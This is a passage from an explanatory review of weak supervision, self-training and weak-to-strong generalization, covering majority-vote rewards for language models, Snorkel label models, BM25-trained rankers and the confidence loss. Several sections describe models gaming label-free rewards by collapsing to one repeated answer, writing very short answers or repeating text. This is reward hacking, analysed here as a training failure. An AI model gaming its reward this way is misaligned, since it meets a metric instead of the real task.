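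Wen and colleagues then added labels from a clustering method for five passes through the data, varying when in training they began doing so. The extra labels helped most when added at the beginning, when the model's own pseudo-labels contained the most mistakes. This supports their view that early errors do the most damage. But they measured confirmation bias by the accuracy of the final pseudo-labels, which does not distinguish mistakes that training reinforced from mistakes it left uncorrected.

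Mean Teacher, a method from 2017, was designed to weaken this feedback loop by using a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's, so a sudden change in the student has little immediate effect on the labels. In Arazo and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, Mean Teacher had a test error of 27.5 per cent with 500 labels and 11.4 per cent with 4,000, while their own full method had errors of 8.8 and 6.0 per cent. Averaging can smooth out the student's temporary mistakes, but persistent ones will eventually reach the teacher.

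### Language models that reward their own answers

Developers often train language models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program rewards those that match the known solution. If nobody knows the solution, the program can reward the model's most common answer instead. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this majority vote to train models on the test questions without the solutions.

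Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9 per cent, although it did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a smaller model trained on another set of competition problems, its single answers became over 20 points more accurate than its original majority vote, which had been its first teacher.

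Zuo and colleagues found that rewards can be mostly correct even when the vote is wrong. On AIME, the vote was initially right on only 37 per cent of questions, but 92 per cent of the rewards matched those the true solutions would have given. If the model gives 100 wrong answers to a question and the most common one appears 17 times, the program wrongly rewards those 17 but correctly gives the other 83 nothing.

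When the majority answer to a question is wrong, a program that rewards agreement with the majority rewards only wrong answers. It still correctly withholds reward from wrong answers that differ from the majority, which makes the training signal look better than it is. This benefit shrinks as training makes the model more consistent, because fewer of its wrong answers then differ from the majority.

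Some of the gain may also have come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learning to finish its answers within the limit of 3,072 tokens (words or parts of words), rather than from better mathematics. Before training, it correctly answered 25.9 per cent of the easiest problems in the MATH-500 benchmark and 22.3 per cent of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference. After training, the figures were 71.2 and 39.2 per cent, and the average length of its answers to the easiest problems had fallen from 2,339 tokens to 624.

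Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward on larger training sets. With 17,398 problems from the DAPO collection, accuracy on other tests at first rose about as fast as it did with true solutions. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model ended up writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This maximizes the majority-vote reward, because identical answers always agree with the majority.

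He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested the majority vote and four measures of the model's confidence as rewards, and accuracy rose and then fell with all five. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. When the reward was low average uncertainty per token, it repeated itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

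He and colleagues also prove that a majority-vote reward drives the model towards always giving its original majority answer. Let p be the probability of that answer and β the strength of a penalty on changing the model. If each update went all the way to the optimum, the new probability would be

p e^(1/β) / [p e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. With β equal to 1, it would raise a probability of 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93 over three updates. Actual updates raise it by less.

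However, the proof assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes. If that were true, accuracy on the training questions would level off at the accuracy of the original vote. Zuo and colleagues' models rose above that level, and Shafayat and colleagues' model gave the same answer to nearly every problem, so some majority answers must have changed in both experiments. The theorem explains why the model becomes more confident, but not why it can improve on the vote or collapse to a single answer.

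Majority answers can change partly because training on one question affects the answers to others. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confident answers. Its preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one, while on the other 22 it only became more confident. They then trained the model separately on each of six problems where the answers with the highest reward were mostly wrong. In each case, the model learned to solve two other problems, the same two it had learned to solve when trained on them directly, so it may already have been close to solving them.

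The rise and fall in accuracy resembles the U-shaped error curve in Wu and colleagues' theorem, but in their model the decline comes from forgetting, not from reinforcing wrong answers.

### What separates helpful loops from harmful ones

How well self-training works depends largely on what the model already knows. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models trained with label-free rewards in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had covered well, could improve on other tests. Llama models did not, and Qwen models also struggled with noisy rewards on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. When Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama model more pretraining on mathematics and finetuned it on worked reasoning, it improved too, which suggests that the difference came from training rather than the model's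 design. Zuo and colleagues also reported gains for Llama models, but measured those gains on the questions the models had trained on.

Self-training is less likely to collapse on easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues repeated their experiment using only the one-third of the DAPO problems on which the model's answers agreed most often. Training did not collapse even after three passes through the data, and the model was about as accurate as one trained on the full collection with true solutions. Selecting these problems requires no solutions, but it works only if agreement is a good sign of correctness when training begins.

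A majority vote can also be wrong just because the sample is too small. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where the model's most probable answer is itself wrong. Taking more samples reduces chance errors, but when the most probable answer is wrong, it makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

Shafayat and colleagues also prevented the collapse by storing the original model's majority answers and using them as fixed labels throughout training. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Giving the same answer to every problem no longer earns the maximum reward, because the stored answers differ between problems. Zuo and colleagues attribute their models' continued improvement to updating the labels as the models improve, but this result suggests that updating sometimes adds more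 risk than benefit.

Training on only a few questions also limits the damage. On the 30 AIME problems, Shafayat and colleagues' model soon gave the same answer to a given problem almost every time. Its answers then had the same reward, so it had nothing left to learn from, and its accuracy stayed high. With thousands of problems, the model keeps encountering new ones on which it can earn more reward by becoming more consistent. Stopping early can prevent the collapse that follows, and true solutions to 1 per cent of the DAPO problems were enough to find a good stopping point.

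Other methods bring in information from outside the loop. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes the collapse to rewards that come from the model being trained and a single view of the data. It reports stable training when the reward comes from another view or a source separate from the current model. As in co-training, mistakes shared by both views would remain. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining more votes each round. He et al. also report early evidence of steady improvement when the reward comes from checking an answer, which is often easier than finding one.

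More accurate labels do not always make a self-training loop safer. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025), a strong Qwen model learned eight tasks from a weaker model's labels and then relabelled the same data. The new labels were more accurate, but a second copy of the strong model did worse when trained on them than on the weaker model's labels. A mixture of the two gave results in between.

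Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of diversity in the strong model's labels. Their evidence for overconfidence is that the strong student was wrong on some examples that its supervisor had labelled correctly. This shows that the two models disagreed, but not how confident the student was. Another possible explanation is that a copy of the strong model easily learns the strong model's mistakes, because they follow patterns that both models represent well. The weaker model makes more mistakes, but they may be harder for the strong model to reproduce.

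## Deployed systems and benchmarks: models trained on hand-written rules

When Shafayat and colleagues stopped a model from updating its own labels, training became much more stable. Hand-written rules have the same advantage because they do not change as the student learns. A student trained on their labels can improve on the rules by correcting their mistakes and by classifying the many examples they leave unlabelled.

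In programmatic weak supervision, labelling functions may search for keywords, look up facts in a database or reuse an existing model's predictions. A label model estimates how accurate each function is, usually without true labels, and combines the functions' votes into one probability for each example. The end model then trains on those probabilities. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues proposed this approach in 2016 as "data programming", and Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built Snorkel, the first complete system for it.

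### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The label model can estimate accuracy without true labels because accurate rules tend to agree with each other. Suppose three rules each vote on every film review, with +1 for positive and −1 for negative. Positive and negative reviews are equally common, and each rule is as accurate on one class as on the other. Let a be the average product of a rule's vote and the true label, so that the rule is right on a share (1 + a)/2 of reviews. If the rules make their mistakes independently, then for any two of them

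average of (vote 1 × vote 2) = a₁ × a₂

We can calculate the left-hand side from the votes alone. Suppose it is 0.24 for the first and second rules, 0.12 for the first and third, and 0.08 for the second and third. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third cancels a₂ and a₃:

a₁² = (0.24 × 0.12)/0.08 = 0.36

So a₁ is 0.6, and the first rule is right on 80 per cent of reviews. The same calculation gives 70 per cent for the second rule and 60 per cent for the third. Values of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 would fit the votes equally well, so we also have to assume the rules are better than chance.

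The label model gives more weight to more accurate rules. If the first rule votes positive and the other two vote negative, the odds that the review is positive are 4 × 3/7 × 2/3, or 8/7, a probability of 0.53. A majority vote would call the review negative. In this example the weighted vote always follows the first rule, so it is right on 80 per cent of reviews, while the majority vote is right on 78.8 per cent. The probabilities may help the end model more than the extra 1.2 points do, because they mark a review with three positive votes (0.93) as a much safer example than a disputed one (0.53).

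The method fails when one rule is a copy of another. Suppose the second rule is replaced with a copy of the third, which is right 60 per cent of the time. The two copies always agree, so their average product is 1, while each has an average product of 0.12 with the first rule. The formula then gives a₁² = (0.12 × 0.12)/1, so the first rule appears to be only 56 per cent accurate and the copies appear to be perfect. Ratner and colleagues give a similar example with ten rules, of which five are identical and no better than chance, and five are independent and 99 per cent accurate. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates accuracies of 100 per cent for the first five and 50 per cent for the others.

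Snorkel therefore searches the votes for pairs of rules that are correlated beyond what their accuracy explains. Ratner and colleagues tested this on 125 rules that workshop participants had written to find married couples in news articles, many of them probably redundant. With correlations included in the label model, the combined rules had an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's own set. (F1 combines precision, the share of a system's findings that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases it finds.)

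Other systems assume independence. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) reports that minor violations of the assumption do not noticeably harm the final model. *SALUS* (2026), which uses rules to find wrong reference answers in benchmarks for turning questions into database queries, reports an average correlation of 0.081 between the votes of rules from different categories. The low correlation is encouraging but hard to interpret, because independent rules also have weakly correlated votes if they are not very accurate. In the film example, the votes of the rules that are right 70 and 60 per cent of the time have a correlation of 0.08.

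### How much the end model adds

Ratner and colleagues tested Snorkel on four tasks in extracting facts from text. Two came from deployments. They worked with the US Food and Drug Administration to extract chemical reactions from research abstracts, and with the Department of Veterans Affairs and Stanford's hospitals to extract reports of pain from patients' notes. The other two tasks were to find statements that a chemical causes a disease and mentions of married couples in the news. The end model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in sequence.

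| F1 score | Rules combined by label model | End model, unweighted votes | End model, label model's probabilities | End model, hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 33.8 | 48.6 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain in patients' notes | 74.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemicals and diseases | 38.5 | 42.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples | 57.4 | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

The end model outperformed the combined rules on three of the four tasks. In the first two, most of the gain came from training an end model at all, since it did much better than the rules even when trained on their unweighted votes. On chemicals and diseases, the PGR was (45.3 − 38.5)/(47.3 − 38.5), or 0.77. On married couples, the end model did worse than the rules, but it did no better when trained on hand labels, so it was not a stronger student.

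These scores do not separate corrected mistakes from newly covered examples, and most of a gain can come from the latter. Suppose rules label 300 of 1,000 film reviews with 80 per cent accuracy, and we guess the other 700 at random. Overall accuracy is then 59 per cent. If the end model is right on 85 per cent of the covered reviews and 75 per cent of the others, its accuracy is 78 per cent. Only 1.5 of the 19 points gained come from doing better than the rules on the reviews they covered.

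In Snorkel, much of the gain probably came from examples that the rules left unlabelled. The precision and recall figures imply that, for every 1,000 real chemical reactions, the rules found 216 and raised about 59 false alarms, while the end model found 392 with about the same number of false alarms. For every 1,000 real relations between chemicals and diseases, the rules found 304 and the end model found 543, but false alarms rose from about 280 to about 860. One of the relations the end model found was between magnesium and myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, in a sentence that none of the 33 rules had labelled. The test also favoured this kind of gain, because Ratner and colleagues removed half the relations from the database that some rules consulted, then tested only on relations missing from the remaining half.

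According to the theory of data programming, adding unlabelled data reduces the end model's error at the same rate as adding hand-labelled data. Lang and colleagues object that the proof assumes an example contains no information about its true label beyond what the weak label provides. If that were true, an end model could never improve on its labels. They treat correcting wrong labels and covering examples the rules skipped as separate effects, and prove error bounds that account for both.

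### Rules at Google

*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) tested a larger version of Snorkel on three classification problems at Google. For one, a developer wrote ten rules to detect content on a particular topic and applied them to 684,000 unlabelled items. For another, a developer wrote eight rules to detect mentions of a category of products and applied them to 6.5 million items.

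Some of the rules used web crawls or language-processing models that took too long to run on live content. The end model was a simple classifier (logistic regression) that used only features available quickly. As in co-training, teacher and student therefore saw partly different features, though the errors in one set may not have been independent of the other. Without the rules that used the slow resources, the end model's F1 score fell by about a quarter on topics and two-fifths on products.

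Bach and colleagues report scores only as a percentage of a baseline, for confidentiality. The baseline is the same kind of classifier trained on the hand-labelled examples that the developers consulted while writing rules, about 11,000 for topic classification and 14,000 for product classification.

| F1 score relative to the baseline (per cent) | Topics | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Rules combined by label model | 93.9 | 102.7 |
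| End model, equal weights for all rules | 109.0 | 103.2 |
| End model, label model's weights | 117.5 | 105.2 |

The end models did better than the combined rules on both tasks, though only slightly on products. On topics, the label model's weights almost doubled the end model's precision, at some cost in recall. Without absolute scores, we can't tell whether the 17.5 per cent improvement on topics was a rise from 40 to 47 or from 80 to 94.

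Bach and colleagues also trained the classifier on increasing numbers of hand labels. It took roughly 80,000 to match the rules on topics and 12,000 on products. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the baseline, which scored lower than the rules with 14,000 hand labels. The rules for products still seem to have saved little labelling, since the developers already had more than 12,000 hand-labelled examples.

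The third problem was to identify certain events as they happened, using 140 existing rules and models as labelling functions. A neural network trained on the label model's output found 58 per cent more of these events than the same network trained to flag an event whenever any one source did. This shows that a network can miss many events if its sources are combined poorly, though not that the network outperformed those sources. The estimated accuracies also revealed some low-quality sources that the engineers had not known about, which they then fixed or removed. Small benchmarks rarely test this use of a label model, because ten rules are much easier to check by hand than 140.

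### Learning to search from an old formula

Search engines offer a purer test of whether a student can correct its teacher. *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision* (Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues, 2017) used a single teacher, the classical formula BM25. It scores a document by how often the words of a query appear in it, with adjustments for rare words and long documents. BM25 scores every document, so the student can't gain by covering examples that its teacher skipped.

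They ran BM25 on about six million real queries and trained neural networks on its results. They then tested the networks on other queries, for which people had judged which documents were relevant. The scores below are mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the list.

| Ranking method | News articles | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.250 | 0.102 |
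| Student given the statistics BM25 uses | 0.219 | 0.070 |
| Student given words, trained to predict BM25's scores | 0.242 | 0.100 |
| Student given words, trained to predict BM25's preference between two documents | 0.284 | 0.139 |
| The same student, trained only on human judgements | 0.179 | 0.068 |
| The same student, trained on BM25's preferences and then human judgements | 0.291 | 0.152 |

The best student trained only on BM25's output outperformed BM25 by 13 per cent on news and over 35 per cent on web pages. It needed a different representation from its teacher's. Networks given only BM25's own statistics overfitted and did worse than BM25, but those that learned a vector for each word could treat words with similar meanings as similar, whereas BM25 counts exact matches.

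The training objective also mattered. A network trained to reproduce every score exactly has to reproduce small errors in the scores too. A network trained to predict which of two documents should rank higher doesn't have to reproduce many of these errors, because they don't change the order.

Pretraining can't be the main reason the student outperformed BM25, because the best network started with random word vectors and learned them from BM25's output. This differs from the explanation Burns and colleagues suggest, that a strong student succeeds because pretraining has already taught it most of what the task requires. Fixed vectors pretrained on Google News scored only 0.188 on the news articles, even when the network learned how much weight to give each word. Starting from pretrained vectors and then adjusting them helped when training data was scarce, but the advantage disappeared at about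 the point where the student overtook BM25.

However, Dehghani and colleagues used BM25 with its default settings, so a tuned version might have been harder to beat. The student also reordered only the 2,000 documents that BM25 had ranked highest for each query, so it still relied on its teacher to find them.

Later work found similar gains with stronger students. *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision* (2019) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on labels from several weak sources, without any true labels. It reports that BERT beat BM25 by a large margin on three data sets. Dehghani and colleagues had also suggested using the trained student to label data for another student. *Generalized Weak Supervision for Neural Information Retrieval* (2023) develops this idea into a form of self-training, in which each round's rankers become the teachers for the next round.

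### Elaborate label models and majority vote

Researchers have put much effort into better label models, but the benefit is often small. Lang and colleagues write that most methods of combining rules do not significantly outperform a majority vote once the end model has been trained. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding from WRENCH, a 2021 benchmark for comparing label models, that majority vote is one of the most consistent methods across tasks.

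Ratner and colleagues explain why weighting the rules should often add little over a majority vote. If most examples receive only one vote, a label model has few conflicts to settle. If most receive many votes and the rules are better than chance on average, the majority is nearly always right. Weights can help most between these extremes, where a few rules often disagree. In the deployment with the Food and Drug Administration, each candidate received an average of 1.2 votes, and the weights improved label accuracy by only 0.1 points over a majority vote.

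Even so, the end model's F1 score on that task was 5.5 points higher with the label model's probabilities than with unweighted votes. Only 4 per cent of the candidates were real reactions, so a few changed labels could affect F1 much more than accuracy. The probabilities may also have helped the end model give less weight to doubtful labels.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of combining votes on harder tasks. The columns below cover, in order, sentences in online terms of service that may be unfair to consumers, relations between chemicals and proteins, and requests to a voice assistant. The end models were trained first on the rules' labels and then on the stated number of true (clean) labels.

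| Test score (per cent) | Contract terms, 100 clean labels | Proteins, 200 clean labels | Voice requests, 127 clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 48.3 | 68.5 | 81.1 |
| Dawid–Skene (1979) | 47.7 | 65.4 | 79.7 |
| Snorkel | 46.2 | 64.9 | 81.1 |
| FlyingSquid (2020) | 23.2 | 64.0 | 75.1 |
| Clean labels only, no rules | 25.3 | 58.5 | 75.3 |

No label model beat a majority vote in these comparisons, and FlyingSquid did much worse on the contract terms. The scores for contract terms are F1 and the others are accuracy. Training on clean labels afterwards probably narrowed the differences between methods, so the scores don't directly measure the quality of the labels each method produced. But the results suggest that a developer would usually do better to improve the rules than to look for a more sophisticated way of combining them.

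### What the clean labels could have done instead

Weak supervision usually still uses some true labels, which developers need to test their rules, choose training settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu, Shen and colleagues argued that these labels might be more useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues report that, in that study, finetuning on only 50 true labels matched or beat certain weak-supervision methods on many benchmark data sets. Fifty labels are rarely expensive, and a developer may need at least that many to tune a weakly supervised model.

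Zhang and colleagues reproduced this result but attributed it to benchmarks that were too easy. They measured the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which ordinary supervised training matches training that also uses the rules. It was below 200 on four of six older data sets. On two new tasks, classifying bank customers' queries into 77 types and Amazon reviews into 31 product categories, it was above 1,000. On the contract terms, supervised training still lagged after using all 200 available labels, with an F1 score of 34.7 compared with 58.2 when the rules were also used.

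Better rules also raised the crossover point. With advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, Zhang and colleagues changed the keywords for the protein task and made seven rules account for the distance between the two names in the text. The crossover point for F1 rose from about 800 labels to 1,600, although accuracy improved less.

This is a good reply to the claim that 50 labels are enough, but the new tasks also need more labels because they have more classes. Fifty labels can't include an example of each of the 77 types of bank query, and 1,000 labels amount to only 13 per type. The crossover points also leave out the clean examples that people consulted while writing the rules, 250 for the Amazon reviews and 24 for the contract terms. The supervised models did not train on these. Counting them would reduce the rules' advantage on the Amazon reviews but not remove it.

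The time people spend may be a fairer basis for comparing rules with hand labels than the number of labels. Ratner and colleagues ran a workshop in which biomedical researchers spent a day learning to use Snorkel and writing rules to find married couples in the news. The models trained on their rules had an average F1 score of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours' worth of hand labels, or about 2,500 labels each. The models trained on rules in 2017 were not pretrained language models. Pretrained models can learn from far fewer clean labels, so pretraining has probably reduced the value of hand-written rules, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

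Language models may also reduce the work of writing the rules. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) describes a system that prompts code-writing models such as Codex to produce labelling functions, which then go through the same pipeline as hand-written ones.

Bach and colleagues' comparison of simple classifiers with thousands of hand labels could not show how few clean labels would be enough. Benchmarks can test this, but most keep the task fixed, while the task at Google changed. When the company widened its product category to include accessories and parts, every old negative label became unreliable, and even reusing the old positive labels slightly lowered the classifier's F1 score. Changing a set of rules when the task changes takes much less work than relabelling thousands of examples.

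Zhang and colleagues tested one such change by reusing English rules for voice requests in other languages. They translated the unlabelled requests into English, applied the rules, and trained a model in the original language on the resulting labels. Supervised training needed more than 1,000 clean labels to match this model in Chinese and Japanese. It needed more than 1,500 in Norwegian, where they assumed that only a fifth of the unlabelled requests were available and made up the rest with requests translated from English.

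## Older methods tried on weak-to-strong learning

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried about a dozen of the existing methods for training on bad labels on pretrained students. Most did no better than naive finetuning. Generalized cross-entropy, which reduces the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability, did not help, and neither did dropout or a running average of the student's weights. When the researchers added random errors to the weak labels, the student reproduced the supervisor's labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

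They also tried rewarding consistency, which Wei and colleagues' theorem about self-training relies on. The strong model paraphrased each input, and an extra loss penalized the student for classifying the original and the paraphrase differently. This did not help on the language tasks they selected, perhaps because a large pretrained model already treats most paraphrases alike.

Another experiment kept only the 5 to 20 per cent of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60 per cent accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70 to 80 per cent accurate. The supervisor was usually more confident when it was right, so the remaining labels should have been more accurate. But the filter also left much less data and probably kept the easier examples. In a separate test with true labels and training sets of equal size, students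 generally did worse when they trained only on easy examples.

Burns and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and did not fully tune the methods, so the failures are only weak evidence against any one method.

### The confidence loss

The method that worked best on language tasks was close to the hard version of Reed and colleagues' bootstrapping from 2014. It adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy (CE):

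loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's hardened prediction)

The hardened prediction is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Training on this loss is the same as training on a single mixed target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened prediction

This is Reed and colleagues' formula with β equal to 1 − α, but the two methods fill in the terms differently.

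| | Hard bootstrapping (2014) | Confidence loss (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Label from outside | A single class | The supervisor's probability |
| Weight on the student's own prediction | 0.2 | 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students |
| Hardened prediction | The student's most probable class | "Positive" for the half of the batch with the highest probabilities |
| Start of training | A network already trained in the ordinary way | A pretrained network, with α rising from 0 over the first 20 per cent of training |

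Suppose the supervisor gives a sarcastic, negative review a 0.7 probability of being positive, the student gives it 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. Naive finetuning pushes the student towards 0.7. Hard bootstrapping pushes it towards 0.8, because it rounds the supervisor's label to "positive" and gives that label a weight of 0.8. With α at 0.75, the confidence loss pushes the student towards 0.175, so it becomes more certain that the review is negative.

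Once α is above one half, the target for this review stays below one half however confident the supervisor is, so the weak label can no longer directly reverse the student's classification. For the largest students, α passes one half after about 13 per cent of training, so the weak labels must have most of their effect before then. This schedule suits a student that can already do the task and needs the labels only to identify it. But if the student has picked up a mistake by then, the loss will reinforce it.

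The threshold t guards against a familiar failure of self-training, in which the model puts every example in one class. Burns and colleagues set t separately for each batch so that exactly half the examples counted as positive, which was reasonable because they had balanced their datasets. Setting t this way made little difference in most cases but a significant difference in a few. Simpler penalties on uncertainty, like the one Grandvalet and Bengio had proposed, did worse in finetuning and failed when the classes were very unequal. The balancing is practical only with a few classes, so it is impractical for choosing a chess move.

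With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. For small students it was slightly worse than naive finetuning, as we would expect, since a small student's own predictions are not much better than the supervisor's. The loss also helped little, or did some harm, on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels.

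For reward modelling, the most useful addition was another older idea, training the student on relevant text without labels. Burns and colleagues first finetuned it to predict the chatbot conversations, ignoring which answers people had preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the strong ceiling the same extra training. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student some help that a superhuman one would not get.

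### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of error matters by comparing sets of weak labels with the same accuracy. In the simplest version, they extracted features of science questions from a language model and trained linear classifiers on them. The supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers produced the same number of errors by flipping true labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

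They then combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before they added the errors. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory of random noise and shared blind spots would predict.

The next test used full finetuning. For each dataset, they started with the true labels and flipped as many as the weak model got wrong. They made separate sets of labels by flipping at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest, on those where the strong ceiling was least confident, or on those where it was confidently right. PGR varied widely between these sets of labels.

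Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's errors, they often improved at first and then started to reproduce the errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students started reproducing them much sooner. This last case is almost the same as the example of the teacher that misjudges every long review, and it confirms that a pretrained language model can easily learn such a rule.

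In the most extreme version, they added a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's label, so the student could copy it without understanding the task. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks but gave little protection overall.

### Overfitting to the supervisor

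A student can overfit to its supervisor without memorising any examples. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, so the student saw each comparison only once. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of that pass. The memorisation that Arpit and colleagues studied cannot explain this, so the student must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes that also applied to new examples.

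Stopping training when performance on true labels peaked raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. Stopping by held-out weak labels worked less well, as it tends to when the errors follow a pattern. On language tasks, its PGR was about 10 points lower than that from stopping by true labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, this difference was about 15 points with naive finetuning but only 5 with the confidence loss, which reduced the overfitting. Developers without true labels cannot use them to decide when to stop, so these figures only measure the damage from overfitting.

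Burns and colleagues also found that a student's agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means the student had copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of reviews and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent, the student must have copied mistakes on at least 10 per cent of all reviews. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly by reducing the number of copied mistakes, and in a handful of cases the student matched the true labels more often than it matched the labels it had trained on.

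Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that larger pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. They compare this with Stanton and colleagues' finding that students often fail to match their teachers. But with only two classes, a student that doesn't copy an error gives the correct answer, so the trend could simply mean that larger students are better at the tasks.

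That knowledge may have come partly from similar questions, with good human answers, in the pretraining data. To rule this out, Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two networks trained on unlabelled images with a method called DINO.

| ImageNet accuracy (per cent) | AlexNet supervisor | Student | Same network, true labels | PGR |
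|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet by a clear margin without any training on true class labels. But they trained only a linear layer on top of fixed features, which limited how well they could copy AlexNet's mistakes. In that respect they are closer to the linear classifiers in older experiments on noisy labels than to a fully finetuned language model.

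### Filtering and relabelling

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the language experiments with open models. On 25 datasets, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion. Every model was almost perfect on four of the datasets, and the student outperformed its supervisor on all of the other 21.

The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, which would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if it made no difference. But two tests that also considered the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the few drops in performance were probably large compared with the gains. EleutherAI also estimated that the gap between its two models was in a range where the confidence loss had little effect in the 2023 study. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the large gains reported for GPT-4.

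The other methods EleutherAI tried showed even less promise. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy was trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement, and Zhou and colleagues had found that a second copy did worse. In another, EleutherAI fitted a simple classifier to the student's internal activations and dropped the 10 per cent of examples where the classifier disagreed most with the weak labels. This generally did worse than keeping all the examples.

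Co-teaching also drops labels that look implausible, and researchers are still adapting it to ordinary label noise. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) keeps the exchange between two networks but replaces the rule of selecting small-loss examples. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies co-teaching to astronomy and points out that the standard rule ignores differences in noise between classes, so it may discard informative examples from the cleaner class. A developer with only a weak model's labels could face the same problem.

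Filtering worked better in a study of teachers with a known bias. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, used data sets such as Waterbirds, in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier trained on these photographs may learn to judge the bird by its background. Students outperformed a biased teacher by less when the unlabelled photographs had a more balanced mix of backgrounds. A balanced set probably contains more of the birds that such a teacher mislabels.

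Their remedy is to train the student as usual, select the examples on which it is most confident, and retrain it on the weak labels for those examples with generalized cross-entropy. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative gain ranged from 4.3 per cent on one data set to 11.7 per cent on another.

Much of this gain came from the selection, so the result does not necessarily contradict the failure of generalized cross-entropy in 2023. Without the selection, accuracy was 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points lower. Replacing generalized cross-entropy with the ordinary version lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 1 point when the teacher was biased, and by 1 to 3.5 points when the teacher had learned from balanced data. Liu and colleagues also trained only the last layer of image models, so their students were less able to copy the teacher than a fully finetuned student would be.

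### Learning when to trust a label

Some later methods use true labels from one task to decide when to use weak labels on another. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained a strong model to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, using true labels from ARC, a set of school science questions. On a new task, the student trained on its own answer when this prediction was above 0.8. Otherwise it used the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

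The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor. The models were tested on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and questions that need common sense (CosmosQA).

| PGR | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Adjustment towards similar questions only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
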